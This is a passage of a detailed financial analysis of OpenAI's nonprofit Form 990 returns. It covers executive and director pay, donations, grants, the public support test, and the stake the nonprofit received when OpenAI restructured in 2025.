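The return is also inconsistent about whether the nonprofit paid Shear and Clark, and OpenAI does not explain why. In the pay table, OpenAI lists Shear's $3,720 and $50,000 of Clark's pay as coming from the nonprofit. But the nonprofit's expenses for officers' compensation, other salaries, benefits and payroll taxes are all zero. In Schedule O, OpenAI states that a related organization paid or reimbursed Shear.

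Shear's hours are odd too. OpenAI recorded him as working 40 hours a week for the nonprofit and none for the companies, though he had taken over running all of OpenAI. It recorded Altman as working 5 hours a week for the nonprofit and 35 for the companies.

Most of this would make sense if the nonprofit put Shear and Clark on its own payroll and issued their wage forms, and OpenAI Global, the main operating company, then reimbursed it. That would fit the count of two employees and the $62,675 that OpenAI reports for employees shared with OpenAI Global, which is enough to cover the $53,720 and some payroll taxes.

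But the nonprofit did record an expense in 2022 and 2024. ProPublica lists executive compensation of $58,226 for 2022, when the nonprofit also paid Clark $50,000, and $12,933 for 2024, exactly what it paid him that year. Either OpenAI changed how it treated the refund for one year or somebody made a mistake. The sums are trivial, but anyone who read only the expense page would conclude that the nonprofit paid nobody in 2023.

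### Directors' fees before and after the crisis

OpenAI had paid some of its outside directors before 2023, and it began paying all of them afterward. The ProPublica figures show:

| Year | Outside directors who received pay | Paid by |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Shivon Zilis $200,000 | The nonprofit |
| 2021 | Zilis $100,000; Will Hurd $67,433 | Related organizations |
| 2022 | Zilis and Hurd $75,000 each | Related organizations |
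| 2023 | None | None |
| 2024 | Lawrence Summers $143,702; Adam D'Angelo, Bret Taylor and Sue Desmond-Hellmann $140,000 each; Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo $127,500 each; Paul Nakasone $99,030; Zico Kolter $53,494 | Related organizations |

The figures come without a description of the work, so some of the earlier money, especially Zilis's $200,000, may have been for something besides board meetings. From 2021 the amounts look like a fee of $100,000 a year. Hurd joined in May 2021 and received $67,433, about two-thirds of that, and the $75,000 that he and Zilis each received in 2022 would be three-quarters. If so, OpenAI stopped paying them in the autumn of 2022, which would explain why neither received anything for the months they served in 2023.

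OpenAI did not pay D'Angelo, Helen Toner or Tasha McCauley in any year through 2023, according to ProPublica's figures. They were the three outside directors who voted to remove Altman in November 2023, and they had no board fees to lose by doing so.

The board that replaced theirs was paid. Its eight outside directors received $971,226 for 2024, all from related organizations. That was more than the nonprofit's income for the year, which was $691,271. These directors were supposed to put the nonprofit's mission ahead of the company's profits, but the company's side of the organization paid them. Paying directors is common in business, and the IRS test of independence allows it.

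Brockman and Sutskever also appear on the 2024 return, as former directors. Brockman's reportable pay rose from $65,000 to $240,176, and Sutskever, who left in May, received $108,149. Clark's pay from all sources fell to $216,021.

The next return should show whether the directors' fees rose again in 2025, when the restructuring gave most of them a second board seat. The New York Times obtained that return around the start of December 2026, but the passage of its report that appears in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) covers the nonprofit's assets and grants and gives no pay figures.

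## The nonprofit's money, its grants and the stake it did not value

OpenAI's nonprofit took in $5.4 million in 2023, spent $2.9 million and ended the year with $21.1 million in net assets (assets minus liabilities). Those figures leave out its most valuable holding, a claim on the future profits of the company behind ChatGPT, because OpenAI put no value on it.

### One good year for donations

The returns for 2022 and 2023, and ProPublica's figures for 2024, give this comparison:

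| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions | $1,611 | $5,023,159 | $4,433 |
| Investment income | $42,874 | $340,089 | $686,838 |
| Total revenue | $44,485 | $5,363,248 | $691,271 |
| Expenses | $1,294,149 | $2,866,846 | $7,775,308 |
| Surplus or deficit | −$1,249,664 | $2,496,402 | −$7,084,037 |
| Net assets at year-end | $18,635,938 | $21,132,340 | $14,048,303 |

Donations made 2023 the nonprofit's only year with a surplus between 2020 and 2024. Schedule B of the return lists large donors, but a public charity may withhold their names, and the public copy has a single entry marked "RESTRICTED", which could stand for one donor or several. OpenAI answered "no" when asked about gifts from related organizations, so the money did not come from its own companies. That answer doesn't cover Microsoft or other outside investors, though nothing in the return suggests they gave.

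Cash made up $20.7 million of the nonprofit's $22.7 million in total assets, and most of the rest was $1.6 million that an affiliate owed it. OpenAI reported all the cash as non-interest-bearing. Investment income doubled in 2024, so either this was temporary or OpenAI entered the cash on the wrong line.

### Where the cost of the crisis went

Grants accounted for 92% of the nonprofit's spending. Of the remaining $225,134, accountants received $152,290 and lawyers only $7,685, which is very little for the year of the board crisis. OpenAI appears to have reported $139,639 in legal fees for 2022. The nonprofit's total costs other than grants fell by about three-quarters, from $930,816 in 2022 to $225,134 in 2023.

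The $7,685 does not show how much the crisis cost OpenAI, because the for-profit companies presumably paid most of the legal bills. OpenAI Global also reimbursed the nonprofit for $535,966 of expenses, which may have included some of those bills. That sum does not appear in revenue, so OpenAI probably subtracted it from the expenses it reported. Some of the cost also belongs to 2024, because WilmerHale finished its review that March.

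The nonprofit reported spending nothing on lobbying in 2023, though it had chosen a tax rule that would have let it spend up to $293,166 without penalty. Any lobbying that OpenAI's companies paid for would be in their own accounts, not on this form.

The main accounts also show no rental income from the nonprofit's lease to OpenAI Global, which OpenAI reported at its fair market value of $2,426,005. Most likely the nonprofit was itself a tenant and passed its rent on to OpenAI Global, so the two amounts canceled out. The nonprofit reported no occupancy costs, and its property consisted almost entirely of leasehold improvements, the alterations a tenant makes to a building. OpenAI had reported rental income of $1,000,000 in 2019 and $515,000 in 2020, according to ProPublica.

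The nonprofit's three itemized transactions with OpenAI Global add up to $3.0 million, more than its total expenses. The main accounts show little sign of them beyond the $1.6 million receivable, though none of this suggests that money went missing.

### Who received the grants

The nonprofit gave away $2,641,712 in 2023, seven times as much as in 2022. OpenAI lists the US grants in Schedule I and the foreign ones in Schedule F:

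| Recipient | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| New York University | $395,000 | Ethics and journalism |
| Duke University | $333,333 | Research on AI morality |
| Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit | $333,333 | Research to ensure AI safety |
| Operation HOPE, a financial education charity | $250,000 | Research on AI and economic opportunity |
| Khan Academy | $100,000 | Its AI tutor, Khanmigo, for school districts |
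| Creative Commons | $50,000 | Research support |
| Seven other US organizations | $748,000 | Mostly "democratic inputs" to AI |
| One person in the US | $106,000 | Research on AI systems |
| Four foreign organizations | $288,000 | AI research |
| One person in East Asia | $38,046 | "Democratic inputs" to AI |

OpenAI used "democratic inputs" to mean experiments with "a democratic process for deciding what rules AI systems should follow". The seven US organizations, which included Harvard and the universities of Illinois, Michigan and Washington, received between $100,000 and $110,000 each. The last three rows of the table probably belong to the same program, because OpenAI gave the US individual a similar amount and described only the democratic experiments when explaining how it monitored its foreign grants. If so, the program received about $1.18 million, or 45% of the total, and was the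 nonprofit's largest cause by a wide margin.

The grants to Duke and the Center for AI Safety are each a third of $1 million, so they look like single installments of larger awards. OpenAI may have paid a similar installment the year before, when its grants totaled $363,333.

The return gives little evidence of what the money achieved. Schedule I of Form 990 has a part where grantmakers describe how they monitor their US grants, and OpenAI left it blank. For foreign grants, it wrote only that it monitors the use of funds and has "review factors" for evaluating recipients. In describing the year's accomplishments, it named partners but reported no findings.

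One of those partners, the American Journalism Project, is not on the list of grants. The list covers every US organization that received more than $5,000 from the nonprofit, so any substantial support in 2023 must have come from one of the companies.

That support may be part of the "over $15M" in grants and credits that OpenAI mentions in the same description. This larger sum came through the for-profit companies and is nearly six times the nonprofit's own grants. OpenAI does not break it down into cash and credits for using its models. A credit usually costs the company less to provide than its face value, so the companies probably gave up less than $15 million.

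### The public support test

US tax law divides 501(c)(3) organizations into public charities and private foundations. Private foundations face stricter rules. They must publicly name their large donors and distribute roughly 5% of their investment assets each year, and they generally may not own more than 20% of a business, counting their insiders' holdings. An organization that controls an AI company has good reason to avoid being classified as a private foundation.

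OpenAI Inc qualifies as a public charity by showing that it has broad financial support. It passes the test in Schedule A if public support makes up at least one-third of its total support over five years. Total support consists mainly of donations and investment income. Public support includes only donations, and excludes any part of a donor's gifts over the five years that exceeds 2% of total support. Gifts from governments and other publicly supported charities count in full.

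OpenAI's public share rose from 53.64% on the 2022 return to 98.78% on the 2023 return. A comparison of the two schedules shows why:

| | 2022 return | 2023 return |
|---|---|---|
| Years covered | 2018–2022 | 2019–2023 |
| Contributions | $86,163,935 | $41,269,297 |
| Large-donor excess subtracted | $39,825,320 | None |
| Public support | $46,338,615 | $41,269,297 |
| Investment and other income | $218,691 | $507,946 |
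| Total support | $86,382,626 | $41,777,243 |
| Public share | 53.64% | 98.78% |

(In The Conversation's copy of the 2023 return, the columns are labeled 2018 to 2022, one year too early. The amounts match ProPublica's figures for 2019 to 2023.)

The figure rose only because the subtraction was missing. Without a subtraction, the 2022 figure would have been 99.75%, so the rise is not evidence that OpenAI had attracted a wider range of donors.

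OpenAI withheld its donors' names, but the blank line, if correct, narrows down where the money came from. The 2% limit for 2023 was $835,545. If one private donor had given the whole $5.0 million that year, OpenAI would have had to subtract about $4.2 million. So either at least seven donors shared it, or some of it came from a source exempt from the limit, such as another public charity. By the same reasoning, the $33.6 million that the nonprofit received in 2019 came either from at least 41 donors or partly from an exempt source. An exempt source is more likely, because wealthy people often give through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at public charities, and the charity then counts as the donor.

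OpenAI may also have forgotten the subtraction, and the 2022 return can't show whether it did. OpenAI subtracted $39.8 million on that return, but it had received $49.9 million in 2018, a year that the 2023 calculation no longer included. People who gave only in 2018 could therefore account for the whole $39.8 million.

A mistake would not have changed the nonprofit's status for 2023. Under the form's rules, an organization that fails in the current year can qualify on the previous year's figure, which was 53.64%, well above one-third.

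### A stake with no value on the books

The balance sheet includes neither the nonprofit's "small investment interest" in OpenAI's business nor its right to profits above the caps. The nonprofit entered zero for publicly traded securities, for other securities and for investments related to its programs. In late 2023, employees were preparing to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, almost 3,800 times the nonprofit's reported assets.

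The zero may be acceptable bookkeeping. A Form 990 balance sheet generally follows the filer's own books, which need not show assets at market value. The assets the nonprofit contributed for its investment interest may have had little recorded value. Its right to profits above the caps was also uncertain, since OpenAI was far from reaching them.

OpenAI could also have described the stake in Schedule R, which has columns for the nonprofit's percentage ownership of each partnership and its share of the partnership's income and year-end assets. OpenAI left all of them blank. Its note that the nonprofit "was not allocated any income or loss" explains why the income column is blank, but not the other two.

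OpenAI also answered "no" when asked whether the nonprofit had a "controlled entity" under section 512(b)(13) of the tax code. For this purpose, control means owning more than half of a corporation's stock or of a partnership's profits or capital. Taken literally, the answer means that the nonprofit owned no more than half of any of the companies it controlled. That limit is rough because it is unclear how OpenAI counted the right to profits above the caps, which might one day have been worth most of the business or nothing.

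### From $14 million to $167 billion

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, does value the stake in its return for 2025. According to the New York Times report excerpted by Slashdot, it held about $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares on 31 December 2025. The total of $167 billion makes it the largest US charity by estimated assets, ahead of Harvard and the Gates Foundation. It began 2025 with about $14 million, which matches ProPublica's figure for its net assets at the end of 2024.

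Most of the one-year increase of $167 billion came from the October 2025 restructuring, which gave the nonprofit shares with a market price in place of a right that OpenAI had never valued.

The new company, OpenAI Group, is a public benefit corporation, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside investors' interests. The Times report describes the change as creating a "stand-alone nonprofit", which is misleading because the nonprofit controls the company.

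The restructuring also removed the caps, including those on executives' profits interests, and investors and employees now hold ordinary shares. The Foundation gave up its right to everything above the caps and received about 26% of the company, plus the share rights. IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology site, identifies these rights as warrants, which let the holder acquire shares on set terms. Under the terms OpenAI announced in 2025, the warrants pay off only if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years, so the $26.8 billion is much less certain than the $140.2 billion.

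### Whether the nonprofit got a fair price

OpenAI defends the restructuring largely by pointing to how much wealth it gives the Foundation. Its leaders said the restructuring would make the Foundation "one of the most well-resourced philanthropic organizations in the world", and on paper it has. But even a large stake could be worth less than what the nonprofit gave up.

If 26% of the company was worth $140.2 billion, the whole company was worth about $539 billion. At that value, the old right to everything above the caps was worth more than a 26% stake only if the capped claims totaled less than about $399 billion.

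The comparison changes a great deal if OpenAI becomes more valuable. Suppose that the capped claims were $400 billion and the company eventually paid out $2 trillion. The old right would bring the nonprofit $1.6 trillion, and a 26% stake would bring $520 billion. If the company paid out only $300 billion, the old right would bring nothing and the stake $78 billion. (These sums ignore the small investment interest, the warrants, the timing of payments and any dilution by new investors.)

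The nonprofit exchanged a claim that would pay a huge amount if OpenAI succeeded on the largest scale for one that pays something in most cases. That may be a sensible trade for a charity that wants to make grants soon. It looks worse to anyone who thinks AGI will produce extraordinary profits, the possibility the caps were designed for. The 2023 Form 990 gives neither the caps nor the total of the capped claims, so readers can't use it to check the price.

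In February 2025 a group led by Elon Musk bid $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, including control of OpenAI, and the board rejected the bid. At the end of 2025 the Foundation's stake was worth much more, and the Foundation still controlled OpenAI. This is weak evidence that the exchange was fair, because investors had raised their estimate of OpenAI's value in the meantime.

Critics also object to who made the decisions. *OpenAI Report Card* argues that the overlapping boards made it "never realistic" to expect OpenAI to put the mission ahead of profits. This argument is mainly about control since the restructuring, and it does not show that the price was too low. But it is relevant to the price, because the nonprofit's board also controlled the company whose investors stood to gain from removing the caps. The attorneys general of California and Delaware were the main outside check,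 and they allowed the restructuring on conditions. Their agreement is some evidence that the terms were defensible, but it is not a published valuation.

### What the Foundation gives away now

The Foundation awarded about $41 million to more than 200 organizations in 2025, over fifteen times the nonprofit's grants for 2023. This was more money than it had at the start of the year, so it must have received new funds or deferred some of the payments. By early December 2026, the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over the previous eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to IT之家.

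These sums are still small next to the Foundation's assets. The 2025 grants equal about 0.02% of the $167 billion, and the $1 billion equals about 0.6%. Most of the wealth is in shares of a company that is not yet publicly traded, which limits how fast the Foundation can spend it.

The Foundation's tax status therefore matters much more than it did in 2023. As a private foundation, it would have to distribute roughly $8 billion a year under the 5% rule, and its 26% stake would exceed the usual limit on owning a business. Large dividends could endanger its status as a public charity, because they would add to total support without adding to public support. Selling shares would not, because the support test excludes gains from selling assets.
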